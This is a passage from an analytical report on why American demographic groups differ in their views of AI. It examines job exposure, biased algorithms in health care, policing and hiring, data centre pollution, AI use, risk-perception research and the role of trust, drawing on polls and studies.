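| Hispanic | White | −11 |
| Asian | White | +2 (could be chance) |
| Aged 60–69 | Aged 18–29 | −23 |

The results for education fit both the exposure scores and Quinnipiac's finding that white-collar workers worry more than blue-collar workers about their own jobs. The result for telework fits too, since most work that people can do from home is desk work. But "everyone else" includes people without jobs, who have less reason to worry about a career, so the difference between teleworkers and on-site workers is probably smaller than 10 points.

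Ford and Ford call income irrelevant to career worry, but their data don't support a claim that strong. The estimate for the highest income group has a margin of error of about 9 points, so a difference as large as the one for education could have gone undetected. The model also adjusts for education and telework, two of the main reasons well-paid jobs are more exposed. Still, the results show no sign of the peak that exposure scores would predict. Users with household incomes of $75,000 to $100,000 were no more worried than the poorest users.

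The racial differences are large, given that only 24% of all users were worried. Black and Hispanic workers may hold less exposed jobs than White workers with the same education, but the survey didn't record occupation, so Ford and Ford couldn't check. Their result seems to conflict with the Ipsos poll that Semafor described, in which Black workers were more likely than White workers to predict that AI would replace their jobs. But workers can predict this without worrying about it, and the Ipsos poll wasn't limited to households that use AI.

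That limit matters because some people may avoid AI because they fear it. Among non-users who gave a clear answer, 32% had opted out of AI. White non-users were more likely to have opted out than Asian non-users (by 35 points), Hispanic non-users (by 11 points) and Black non-users (also by 11 points), though the difference from Black non-users could be due to chance. If people who opt out are more worried than other non-users, including them would probably make White adults look even more worried.

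### Why the most exposed are not the most negative

In Quinnipiac's polls, graduates and high earners were the least pessimistic about AI's effect on their daily lives. If fear for their jobs determined people's general view of AI, these groups should have been the most pessimistic.

Part of the reason is that most workers exposed to AI aren't worried about their careers.

Exposure also measures time saved, so the workers AI could replace are often the ones it can help. Ford and Ford cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant raised their productivity by 15% on average, with the largest gains among less experienced agents. But in a survey that Ford and Ford also cite, fewer than one in five workers said AI had made them more productive, and only 11% expected it to increase job opportunities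 in their field.

People in jobs less exposed to AI may gain little from it at work and still have to deal with it elsewhere. A chatbot can't mop floors for a cleaner, but software may screen the cleaner's next job application or insurance claim. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, the poorest respondents were the least comfortable with AI in those roles.

Lower-paid workers are also divided about AI's effect on their own jobs. In a HarrisX poll of workers who earn less than $50,000 a year, reported in Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026), 48% saw potential in AI and 52% were fearful or unclear about how it could affect their jobs. The 52% combines fear with uncertainty, so it doesn't show that most of these workers were afraid.

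### Biased software

Some groups have more reason than others to expect AI to treat them badly. One of the best-documented examples is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Like the health care algorithms that Guillemet and Korpan criticize, it used the cost of a patient's care to measure need. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients to whom the algorithm gave the same risk score.

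Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the second has trouble getting appointments, so the hospital spends $12,000 a year on the first and $8,000 on the second. An algorithm trained on spending will rate the second patient as less needy. If patients get extra help only when their predicted cost is at least $10,000, only the first will get it. Both cost predictions may be accurate, but they don't show that the patients are equally ill.

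Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that they studied one algorithm at one academic medical center. They later developed a fairer version of the algorithm.

A more recent case comes from Britain, where police run about 25,000 searches a month comparing pictures of unknown suspects with some 19 million custody photographs. The government had the National Physical Laboratory test the software. According to Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, the rate of false positives, where the software suggests a match for someone who isn't in the database, was 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for White subjects.

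The government's *Summary* (2025) of the tests says that the bias arises in limited circumstances and that trained staff check every suggested match. It adds that the government has bought a replacement that can run without significant differences between groups. But Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

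The government published these results in December 2025, a year after the Ada Lovelace Institute found that Black and Asian people in Britain were more concerned than the public about police facial recognition. Those respondents can't have been reacting to the results, but the results suggest their concern was reasonable.

It is harder to show that biased software changes attitudes, because the people it harms often don't know about it. Patients who miss out on extra help never see their risk scores, and job applicants are in a similar position. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, so applicants suspected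 that no human had read their applications. Workday denies wrongdoing and says employers control how they sort and reject applicants. No court has decided whether the software discriminates.

*For Me or Against Me?* reports that people tend to see an unfavorable decision as fairer, and react to it less negatively, when it comes from AI than when it comes from a person.

### When the alternative is a biased person

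People who expect unfair treatment from other people might prefer to have a machine decide. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments with 2,819 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants imagined being short of breath and having to choose between two hospitals with scarce equipment. At one, a doctor decided which patients got priority, and at the other an algorithm did.

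Before choosing, some participants also read about unequal death rates. In two of the American experiments, they read that Black people made up 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its COVID-19 deaths, and that White doctors tend to underdiagnose Black patients. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor) to 5 (definitely the algorithm).

| | No information about inequality | After reading about inequality |
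|---|---|---|
| First experiment, Black participants | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| First experiment, White participants | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| Third experiment, Black participants | 2.05 | 2.60 |
| Third experiment, White participants | 2.00 | 2.17 |

Reading about inequality made the algorithm more attractive, and the effect looks larger among Black participants. The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant in the first experiment, but not in the third or in the fourth, which asked for a simple choice. In the fourth, the share of Black, Latino and Indigenous participants who chose the algorithm rose from 21% to 33%, while the share of White participants rose from 17% to 20%. Most people in every group still chose the doctor.

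A second experiment, with 416 students in Singapore, used class instead of race. Reading that COVID-19 had mostly infected low-paid migrant workers made students more favorable to the algorithm if they placed themselves lower on the social ladder, but not if they placed themselves higher. None of the students were low-paid migrant workers themselves, so the effect doesn't seem to require a direct personal threat.

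Bigman and colleagues left out participants who failed to recall whether the text had mentioned inequality. In the third and fourth experiments, the overall effect was no longer significant when they included these people, so the effect may be smaller than the table shows.

Black and White participants gave almost identical answers when nobody had mentioned inequality, which is also the case in an ordinary survey. Wariness of biased doctors may therefore contribute little to the racial gaps that surveys find, even if it can change people's minds when someone brings up inequality.

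The participants also read nothing about biased algorithms. Without such information, people tend to assume that machines are impartial. In the experiments in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, participants expected AI to be more impartial than people, though most still wanted a person to decide.

Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They asked a nationally representative sample of American parents how schools should decide which pupils get scarce tutoring. At first, 63% thought an algorithm was fairer than the alternative they saw, such as a lottery or a counselor's judgment. The parents then read that the algorithm overlooked low-income pupils who moved often. Of those who had thought the algorithm fairer, 37% now recommended against using it.

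Parents with incomes under $30,000 were 8 points more likely to turn against the algorithm than parents with incomes over $100,000, and parents with no more than a high school education were 10 points more likely than college graduates. White parents did not differ significantly from Black or Hispanic parents. The bias concerned poverty rather than race, so these results are what we would expect if people object most to unfairness that could affect their own children.

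### Living near a data center

AI can also affect people who never use it, because its data centers need a lot of electricity. The best-known dispute involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the gas turbines that power its data centers around Memphis, Tennessee. In April 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over a site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. It alleges that xAI built and ran 27 turbines there without the required air permits or the best available pollution controls (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*).

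Tom's Hardware reports in *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* that the facility allegedly emits over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen, each year. In *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, Simon (2026) says the plant is in a Black community. In October a judge rejected the U.S. Justice Department's attempt to have the case dismissed, and xAI's own attempt also failed, according to Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Jones found no final ruling on whether the company broke the law.

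People who live near the turbines have a strong reason to resent AI, but too few Americans live near a data center for this to affect national results much. In a 2025 poll, EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, found that 45% of college graduates were very concerned about AI's environmental effects, compared with 25% of people who hadn't finished high school. If national concern came mainly from living near pollution, it would probably be at least as common among people with less education, who tend to live in more polluted places.

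The local downsides of data centers might matter more in rural areas, where companies are building many of them. EPIC found that 15% of rural residents and 27% of urban residents thought AI would do more to help than hurt them personally. But rural and urban residents also differ in age, education and politics, and EPIC's comparison doesn't adjust for those differences.

### Using AI and expecting to benefit

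People who use AI tend to be more optimistic about it, and some groups use it much more than others. In the Census data, 76% of the richest respondents lived in households that had used AI, compared with 39% of the poorest. The share was 80% among people with graduate degrees and 42% among people who had never attended college.

Using AI might make people more optimistic about it by showing them that it is useful. Optimists might also be more willing to try it, or something else, such as having a job that involves writing, might make people both more optimistic and more likely to use AI. A survey that measures use and optimism at the same time can't distinguish between these explanations.

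Whichever way the influence runs, whether people have ever used AI can't account for the whole income gap. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 38% of the lowest income band had never used AI tools, and 60% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life. In the highest band, the figures were 7% and 41%. For the 31-point difference in use to produce the 19-point difference in pessimism, people who had never used AI would have to be 61 points more pessimistic than people who had (19 / 0.31). About 98% of people who had never used it would then have to expect more harm than good, compared with 37% of people who had. How often people use AI, and what for, may explain more than whether they have ever tried it.

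Age differences also count against the idea that using AI makes people optimistic about it. In the Census data, 69% of adults under 30 lived in households that used AI, compared with 37% of those aged 70 and over. Yet in Pew's survey, adults under 30 were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society.

Humlum and Vestergaard, whose work Ford and Ford summarize, ran an experiment on whether changing beliefs about AI changes its use. They surveyed 100,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations and informed workers about what AI could do. This changed workers' beliefs but had little effect on whether they took up ChatGPT. The result suggests that beliefs about AI's abilities aren't the main driver of use, although hope for personal benefit might still matter. To learn whether use changes attitudes, researchers would need to give AI tools to a random group and compare that group's later opinions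 with everyone else's.

It would also help to follow the same people as they start using AI. The nonprofit Jobs for the Future (JFF) instead surveyed two separate samples a year apart. According to JFF's *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026), the share of workers who used AI at work rose from 35% in 2024 to 38% in 2025, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the same year, the share of people who thought AI did more good than harm for society fell from 45% to 38%, while the share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 41% to 44%. If using AI makes people more hopeful, other factors outweighed that effect over the year.

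### Black workers' expectations of AI

JFF's 2024 survey is the most detailed source on what Black Americans hope to gain from AI. It covered 2,754 people aged 16 and over, including 529 Black and 540 Hispanic respondents. Both groups made up a larger share of the sample than of the population. The table, based on JFF's *AI for Economic Opportunity* (2025), compares Black respondents with the whole sample, which includes them.

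| Percentage who | Black respondents | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Think AI does more good than harm for society | 54 | 45 |
| Think AI does more harm than good for society | 31 | 41 |
| Use AI at least weekly | 53 | 39 |
| Have changed or might change careers because of AI | 45 | 31 |
| Feel a need for new skills because of AI | 71 | 53 |
| Have encountered AI when applying for a job | 30 | 20 |

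Black respondents felt more affected by AI and were also more hopeful about it. Among them, 36% had used AI to try to get a better job, almost twice the share in the whole sample. This could help explain why Black workers might be more likely than White workers to expect AI to replace their jobs but less likely to worry about their careers. People already hoping to change careers have less to lose when AI threatens their current one.

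JFF's "good or harm" question asked about finding jobs, building wealth and securing quality of life. This may explain why its results are so much more positive than Pew's, where Black and White adults were equally likely to expect AI to have a good effect on society. If the polling firm, AudienceNet, used an opt-in panel, careless respondents could also have inflated JFF's results.

JFF's results give little support to the idea that experience of discrimination turns Black Americans against AI. Among people who didn't want to use AI more, 17% of Black respondents and 25% of all respondents gave possible bias or discrimination as a reason. At most about 180 Black respondents were in that group, so the true difference could be small.

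The follow-up in late 2025 found similar urgency among workers of color. In JFF's *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing* (2026), 38% of them planned to change careers because of AI, compared with 23% of all workers.

### Which gaps personal stakes fit

| Observed gap | Fits | Doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar workers worry more about their own jobs | Job exposure | |
| Richer Americans are more hopeful about AI | Use and expected benefit | Job exposure, which should make them more negative |
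| Asian Americans are more optimistic | Use and expected benefit | |
| White Americans are more negative than Black Americans about AI's effect on society | Career worry, in part | Experience of biased software; overall use, which is similar in both groups |
| Black people in Britain are more concerned about facial recognition and welfare software | Risk of unfair treatment | Job exposure |
| Young adults are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society | Career worry | Use, which should make them more hopeful |

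Career worry can explain only a little of the gap between White and Black Americans. Suppose it makes people 30 percentage points more likely to expect AI to harm society. Among people in households that use AI, the 13-point difference in career worry would then produce a gap of about 4 points (0.13 × 30). Those people are 57% of adults, so if career worry made no difference among the rest, the gap among all adults would be about 2 points. The gap in Pew's survey was 8 points.

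Pew's two questions also offer a rough test of this view. If people judge AI by what it will do to them, groups should differ more on AI's effect on them personally than on its effect on society. Among people with an opinion, the gap between lower-income and upper-income adults is larger on personal impact than on society. White and Asian adults, by contrast, differ slightly more on society, and the gap between White and Black adults is about the same on both questions. Personal stakes therefore explain differences by income better than differences by race.

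## The view that social position and worldview explain the gaps

Long before pollsters asked about AI, risk researchers noticed that white men saw less danger than other Americans in almost everything, from nuclear power to suntanning. If AI is another such hazard, concern about it may depend less on how AI affects each group than on people's place in society or how they think society should work.

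### The white male effect

*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) describes a telephone survey of 1,512 randomly selected English-speaking Americans. In late 1992 and early 1993, respondents rated the health risks of 25 hazards, including cigarettes, pesticides and ozone depletion, from 1 (almost none) to 4 (high). Each person's overall score was the average of their 25 ratings.

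White men rated all 25 hazards significantly lower than White women did, and their ratings differed significantly from those of nonwhite men for 20. Among nonwhite respondents, men and women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress. This counts against biological explanations of the gender gap, which should apply to every race. But the survey had only 214 nonwhite respondents, whom the researchers treated as one group, so it could have missed moderate differences between nonwhite men and women.

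The researchers then set aside the White men with the lowest scores, one at a time, until the remaining White men had the same average as everyone else. They had to set aside 246 of the 616 White men, or 40%, according to the accepted manuscript, although later papers usually give the figure as 30%. The table compares those 246 men with all other respondents, including the other White men.

| | Low-scoring White men (%) | Everyone else (%) |
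|---|---|---|
| Have a college degree | 43 | 26 |
| Are politically conservative | 48 | 33 |
| Trust government and industry to manage technology's risks | 48 | 31 |
| Trust the experts who build, run and regulate nuclear plants | 63 | 40 |
| Disagree that the world needs a more equal distribution of wealth | 43 | 31 |

Removing enough low scorers from any group with a low average will make the rest match everyone else, so the finding that a minority of White men produced the whole difference is less surprising than it sounds. Another 124 people, mostly White women, scored below the highest-scoring of the 246 men. Flynn and colleagues didn't compare the two groups, so the attitudes in the table may be typical of anyone who sees little danger in the world, whatever their race or gender.

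Later studies found similar patterns. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane and colleagues, 2000) used a new national survey. According to *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005), it found that Asian men resembled White men in their perception of certain risks. *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk*, a study of a polluted stretch of the Mississippi known as Cancer Alley, found that women and Black residents saw environmental risks as more serious than men and White residents did. It traced the differences largely to people with relatively extreme views, including White men who readily accepted risk.

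### Power or identity

Flynn and colleagues suggest that White men may find the world less dangerous because they run many of its risky activities and profit from them. A person with little say over where a chemical plant goes, and no share in its profits, has more reason to dwell on what could go wrong. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) found that feelings of vulnerability and experience of discrimination helped explain the pattern, but race and gender still predicted people's views of risk after the researchers accounted for both.

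The main rival explanation is based on identity. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) argue in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* that people accept or dismiss claims of danger in whatever way protects their group's standing. This is part of the theory of cultural cognition, which describes worldviews on two scales. One runs from hierarchical (rank and traditional roles should decide who gets what) to egalitarian, and the other from individualistic (people should fend for themselves) to solidaristic (people should depend on one another).

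A factory owner with a hierarchical and individualistic worldview has a motive to doubt evidence that chemicals are poisoning the river, and to believe like-minded people who doubt it too. If the evidence is right, the work that earned the owner respect is shameful, and the government has grounds to interfere. An egalitarian who already distrusts big business has the opposite motive.

Kahan and colleagues surveyed about 1,800 people, measuring both worldview scales and views of environmental, gun and abortion risks. They reported in the 2005 draft that race and sex influenced these views only in combination with certain worldviews. Kahan goes further on his Cultural Cognition Project website, where he says there is no white male effect, only an effect among White men who are both hierarchical and individualistic.

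The two explanations are hard to separate, because people near the top of society may adopt a worldview that justifies their position.

### What each explanation predicts for AI

If power matters most, White men should be less worried about AI than women and minorities are. Americans do tend to think that AI's designers take the views of men and White people into account better than those of other groups, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of men, White adults are seen as relatively well-represented*.

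The identity explanation is harder to apply because its prediction depends on what people associate with AI. If they associate it with private enterprise, individualists should dismiss warnings about it and egalitarians should believe them. If they see it as an attack on traditional work and family life, people with hierarchical worldviews should worry more than others. Either way, worldview should predict concern, and the gaps by race and gender should depend on worldview. Testing this would require measuring worldviews and concern about AI in the same people.

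### The gender gap in AI concern

The gender gap fits the older research. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports these figures from the February survey.

| | Women (%) | Men (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a negative effect on society | 43 | 36 |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on society | 11 | 22 |
| Expect AI to have a negative effect on them personally | 33 | 27 |
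| Expect AI to have a positive effect on them personally | 17 | 29 |
| Say AI is advancing too quickly | 68 | 58 |
| Use chatbots | 47 | 50 |
| Use chatbots daily | 20 | 27 |

Each group has roughly 2,500 people, so the 7-point gap on AI's harm to society is well outside its margin of error of about 3 points. Excluding unsure respondents widens the gap to about 10 points (51% of women and 41% of men). As with income, women and men differ more in how hopeful they are about AI than in how much they fear it.

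Whether people have tried chatbots can't explain much of the gap between men and women. Men were 11 points more likely than women to use them in 2024 and 3 points more likely in 2026, yet women were still more negative. Daily use may matter more, though people's attitudes could instead affect how often they use AI. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) found that worries about AI's effects on things like privacy and jobs help predict how often people use generative AI.

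Women may also object more to uncertainty about AI's effects than to AI itself. Caltech's *New Study Examines Gender Differences in Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Risk* describes research by Magistro, Alvarez and colleagues on about 3,000 Americans and Canadians from a YouGov opt-in panel. They concluded that women's skepticism comes partly from their attitude to risk and partly from their exposure to it. Magistro told Northeastern University (2026) that women supported AI as much as men did when they were certain about its effect on jobs.

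That result suggests that the gender gap would shrink if people knew more about what AI will do to employment. But power could still be a cause. People with less money or job security have good reason to avoid gambles, and Magistro thinks women's exclusion from science and technology contributes to the gap. The survey dates from November 2023, so views may have changed since.

### White men and everyone else

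Race doesn't fit the older pattern, since White adults are the group most likely to expect AI to harm society. Other research also has not found that minorities are generally warier. *From tools to thieves* (2025) asked people for metaphors describing AI. It found that women trusted AI less than men did, but nonwhite participants, especially Black participants, trusted it more than White participants did. Nonwhite participants were also more likely to compare AI to a genie or a god. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), which reviews earlier studies, calls race an inconsistent predictor of attitudes to AI.

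White men could still be unusually relaxed about AI if White women were worried enough to raise the White average. Pew's gender figures aren't broken down by race, but they do limit how much White men and White women could differ. Suppose that, as in 1994, men and women differ among White adults but not among other adults. White adults are about 61.5% of the population in Pew's surveys, so a 7-point gender gap overall would require a gap of about 11 points among White adults (7 / 0.615). About 37% of White men and 49% of White women would then expect AI to harm society, compared with 35% of everyone else.

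In that case only White women would differ from the rest of the population, and White men would resemble it. If the gender gap were 7 points in every racial group, about 40% of White men would be pessimistic, compared with about 32% of other men. White men could be less pessimistic than the average nonwhite adult only if nonwhite men were more pessimistic than nonwhite women, the reverse of the national pattern. These figures assume equal numbers of men and women in each group. They make a white male effect on this question unlikely, though a survey that reported results by race and gender together could settle it.

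Age and class differences in a March 2026 poll of voters give the power explanation some support. According to The Greek Courier (2026), men over 50 and upper-class voters had the most favorable views of AI, with positive opinions 2 points ahead of negative ones in both groups. Among women aged 18 to 49, negative opinions were 41 points ahead.

### Four patterns of concern

The comparisons so far take one question at a time, but *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) groups 5,255 adults by their answers to nine questions in Pew's August 2024 survey. Six asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job loss. The other three asked whether people were more excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation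 would go far enough.

Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, or classes, whose members tend to answer alike. The chance of seeing a particular set of answers is

chance of the answers = sum over all classes of (class's share of the population × chance of each answer in that class, multiplied together)

A computer looks for the class sizes and answer patterns that best fit people's actual answers, then calculates how likely each person is to belong to each class. Suppose there are two equally large classes and two questions. In the first class, 80% of people are very concerned about bias and 80% about job loss, while in the second both figures are 20%. The probability that someone is in the first class and very concerned about both is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. For the second class, it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. A person who is very concerned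 about both therefore has a 94% chance of belonging to the first class (0.32 / (0.32 + 0.02)).

Rafe and colleagues settled on four classes.

| Class | Share of adults (%) | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1 | "Extremely concerned" about all six problems; 79% distrust AI with important decisions |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8 | "Very concerned" about all six; 68% distrust AI |
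| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5 | "Somewhat concerned" about all six; 46% distrust AI |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6 | Mixed levels of concern; 44% more excited than concerned |

The choice of four classes was partly a judgment. The statistical fit kept improving up to seven classes, the most the researchers tried, but the gains slowed after four, and a fifth class would have contained only 1.5% of people. The first three classes look more like steps on a single scale from "somewhat" to "extremely" concerned, although the researchers describe the classes as different in kind. Some people choose the strongest answer on any scale, which could put them in Extreme Alarm even if they are no more worried than others.

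The researchers then tested which traits predicted a person's class, using Concerned Pragmatists as the comparison group and adjusting for the other traits. Men had about twice the odds of women of being AI Ambivalent, the strongest effect for that class apart from the small "other race" category. People aged 65 and over were less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be in the most or the least alarmed class. Education made no significant difference.

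Black respondents had 1.4 times the odds of White respondents of being in Extreme Alarm. If 40% of White people in these two classes were in Extreme Alarm, about 48% of otherwise similar Black people would be. This fits the power explanation. It doesn't necessarily contradict Pew's 2026 results on AI's effect on society, because most of the 2024 questions named a particular harm, and people can be extremely concerned about identity theft without expecting AI to make society worse overall. Hispanic respondents had 1.6 times the odds of White respondents of being AI Ambivalent, which doesn't fit the power explanation well.

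Together, demographic and political traits did little to predict class, scoring 0.025 on a measure of fit where 0 means the traits don't help at all. Two people of the same race, gender, age and party can easily have very different views of AI. The analysis also treated race and gender as separate traits, so it can't show whether White men differ from everyone else.

People in Extreme Alarm also rated speeding, drunk driving and four other road hazards as more serious than people in the other classes. Rafe and colleagues treat this as evidence that worldviews shape concern about AI, although they didn't measure worldviews directly. The pattern fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that some people worry more than others about everything. Cultural cognition predicts that people worry selectively, fearing dangers that discredit their opponents and dismissing those that discredit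 their own side.

### Religion, ideology and party

Religion may also shape how people see AI, but the evidence is limited. In Clearer Thinking's survey, spiritual people were more concerned about AI. However, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* cites work by Karatas and Cutright that found thinking about God made people more willing to accept AI recommendations. The two studies measured different things, and a person could follow a chatbot's advice about a film while fearing what AI will do to society.

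Ideology gives a clearer reason to doubt that AI is like older hazards. The White men who saw little risk in 1994 were disproportionately conservative, but *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that more conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and in AI that makes medical diagnoses. The link between conservatism and perceived risk from AI in general was weaker and could have been due to chance. Rafe and colleagues found a small effect of ideology, but it is hard to interpret because two tables in their paper are inconsistent about which end of the scale is conservative.

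The party gap in concern about AI has reversed since 2023. In both 2021 and 2023, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was about 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, according to Tech Brew (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that this share rose among Democrats from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%. By June 2026, it was 7 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

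A lifelong worldview can't by itself explain a swing of about 22 points in five years. Cultural cognition could explain it if people's associations with AI changed, for example if Republicans began to associate it with their own leaders after regaining the presidency in January 2025. But Democrats' concern had already risen 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president, so a change of government can't be the whole explanation.

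Opinion on AI is still less divided by party than opinion on many political issues. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), which surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, concluded that AI was not a polarized issue, although the parties differed in their trust in scientists. Party also explains very little of the gender gap. In Pew's February survey, Democrats were 6 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm society. Even if women were 10 points more likely than men to be Democrats and 10 points less likely to be Republicans, party would account for only 0.6 points (0.1 × 6) of the 7-point gender gap.

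## Does trust account for the gaps when both are measured together?

Surveys that measure trust and attitudes to AI in the same people test the trust explanation better than comparisons of group averages do. In these surveys, trust predicts how individuals feel about AI, but it explains almost none of the difference between Black and White Americans. It may explain part of the difference between Asian Americans and other groups. Richer people look warier of AI when researchers compare people with equal trust than when they leave trust out of the comparison.

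### What trust would have to do

Trust explains a gap in concern only if the groups differ in trust, trust predicts concern, and the gap shrinks when the analyst compares people with the same level of trust. Researchers in many fields check this with a series of regressions devised by Baron and Kenny. *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas*, for example, uses them to study depression in young adults.

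In a linear regression, the pieces add up:

gap = gap among people with equal trust + (group difference in trust × effect of trust)

The part of the gap that trust mediates is the difference in trust between the groups multiplied by the change in concern associated with each point of trust. Suppose group A scores 1 point lower than group B on a seven-point trust scale, and each additional point of trust is associated with 0.2 points less concern. Group A's lower trust then makes it 0.2 points more concerned. If group A is 0.5 points more concerned overall, trust explains 40% of the gap.

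Suppose group A is 0.1 points less concerned overall, even though its level of trust makes it 0.2 points more concerned. Trust can't explain this gap. Among people with equal trust, group A would be 0.3 points less concerned, so the gap would widen, which statisticians call suppression.

If two groups are about equally trusting, the product in the formula is close to zero, so trust explains little of the gap in concern between them, even if it strongly affects how concerned individuals are.

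### Do the groups differ in trust?

Whether trust accounts for the gaps depends on what people are asked to trust. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports an October 2025 Pew survey of 5,111 adults. The table compares answers to two of its questions with the views of AI that Gottfried and colleagues found four months later.

| | Have a great deal of confidence in scientists (%) | Say science has had a mostly positive effect on society (%) | Expect AI to have a negative effect on society (%) |
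|---|---|---|---|
| Asian adults | 37 | 71 | 24 |
| White adults | 30 | 65 | 43 |
| Hispanic adults | 24 | 57 | 36 |
| Black adults | 26 | 48 | 35 |

The confidence question was about whether scientists act in the public's best interests, which is close to the usual meaning of institutional trust. 77% of White adults and 75% of Black and Hispanic adults had at least "a fair amount" of confidence in scientists. That difference is too small to explain much of the gap in concern about AI risk between these groups.

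The gap between White and Black adults' confidence in scientists used to be larger. In February 2018, 81% of White adults and 69% of Black adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. The gap closed mainly because confidence among White Republicans fell from 85% in April 2020 to 64% in 2025. An explanation of racial differences based on trust in scientists could therefore have held in 2018 but fail now, even if Black Americans' views had not changed.

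White and Black adults still differ by 17 points on whether science has been good for society, but the difference is the opposite of what we would expect if low trust in science explained concern about AI. Black adults are the least positive about science, while White adults are the most negative about AI. Differences by education don't fit that explanation either. Eighty-two percent of people with postgraduate degrees think science has been mostly good for society, compared with 46% of people with a high school education or less, yet graduates were more concerned about AI than other people in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll.

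Trust in AI itself rises with income. In a late 2024 online survey reported in Rutgers RAD Collaboratory's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S*, 62% of people making at least $100,000 had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 47% of all adults. But trusting AI to serve the public is nearly the same as not being worried about it, so this kind of trust can't explain concern.

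### Trust in science and concern about AI

For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Respondents rated their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI from 1 (not at all concerned) to 7 (extremely concerned). The outcomes included fake photos swaying an election, software leading police to over-patrol some communities, and robots becoming conscious. The researchers averaged the eight ratings and ran a regression on the average.

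Trust in science was measured by asking people whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. The table shows how much each trait or belief changed concern, with the others held constant.

| | Change in concern (points) |
|---|---|
| Trust in science, per point on a seven-point scale | −0.17 |
| Support for giving Silicon Valley freedom to innovate, per point | −0.17 |
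| Belief that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI, per point | +0.22 |
| Having used an AI writing tool | −0.26 |
| Being a woman | +0.27 |
| Being White | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| Income, per step up the scale | +0.04 |

People at opposite ends of the trust scale are 6 points apart, so they should differ by about 1 point in concern (6 × 0.17), which is a substantial difference between two individuals.

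Groups differ much less than that. Even a full point's difference in average trust would account for a difference of only 0.17 points in concern, and real groups probably differ by less. Suppose that people who think science has been mostly good for society score 2 points higher on this trust scale than everyone else. The 17-percentage-point gap between White and Black adults in the Pew survey would then amount to a difference of 0.34 points in average trust (0.17 × 2) and 0.06 points in concern (0.34 × 0.17), which is too small to notice on a seven-point scale.

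Trust in science doesn't explain the gender gap either. Women were 0.27 points more concerned than men with the same trust in science. Kennedy and Kikuchi report that 67% of men and 56% of women think science has been mostly good for society. By the same calculation, that difference would add only about 0.04 points to the gap.

These results are a weak test of institutional trust, however, because the science question measures optimism about what science achieves. A person can think science solves problems and still believe that hospitals or technology companies will cheat them. The Silicon Valley question is arguably closer to trust in an institution. A group that scored a point lower on both questions would be 0.34 points more concerned, twice the difference for the science question alone.

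Palm and colleagues also published only the full model, so readers can't see whether the racial gap was larger before they added trust. The estimate for White respondents has a margin of error of about 0.18 points and compares them with everyone else combined. Asian adults are much more optimistic than other groups, so including them in the comparison group could hide a gap between White and Black respondents. The respondents came from an opt-in panel.

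### Trust in governments, companies and AI systems

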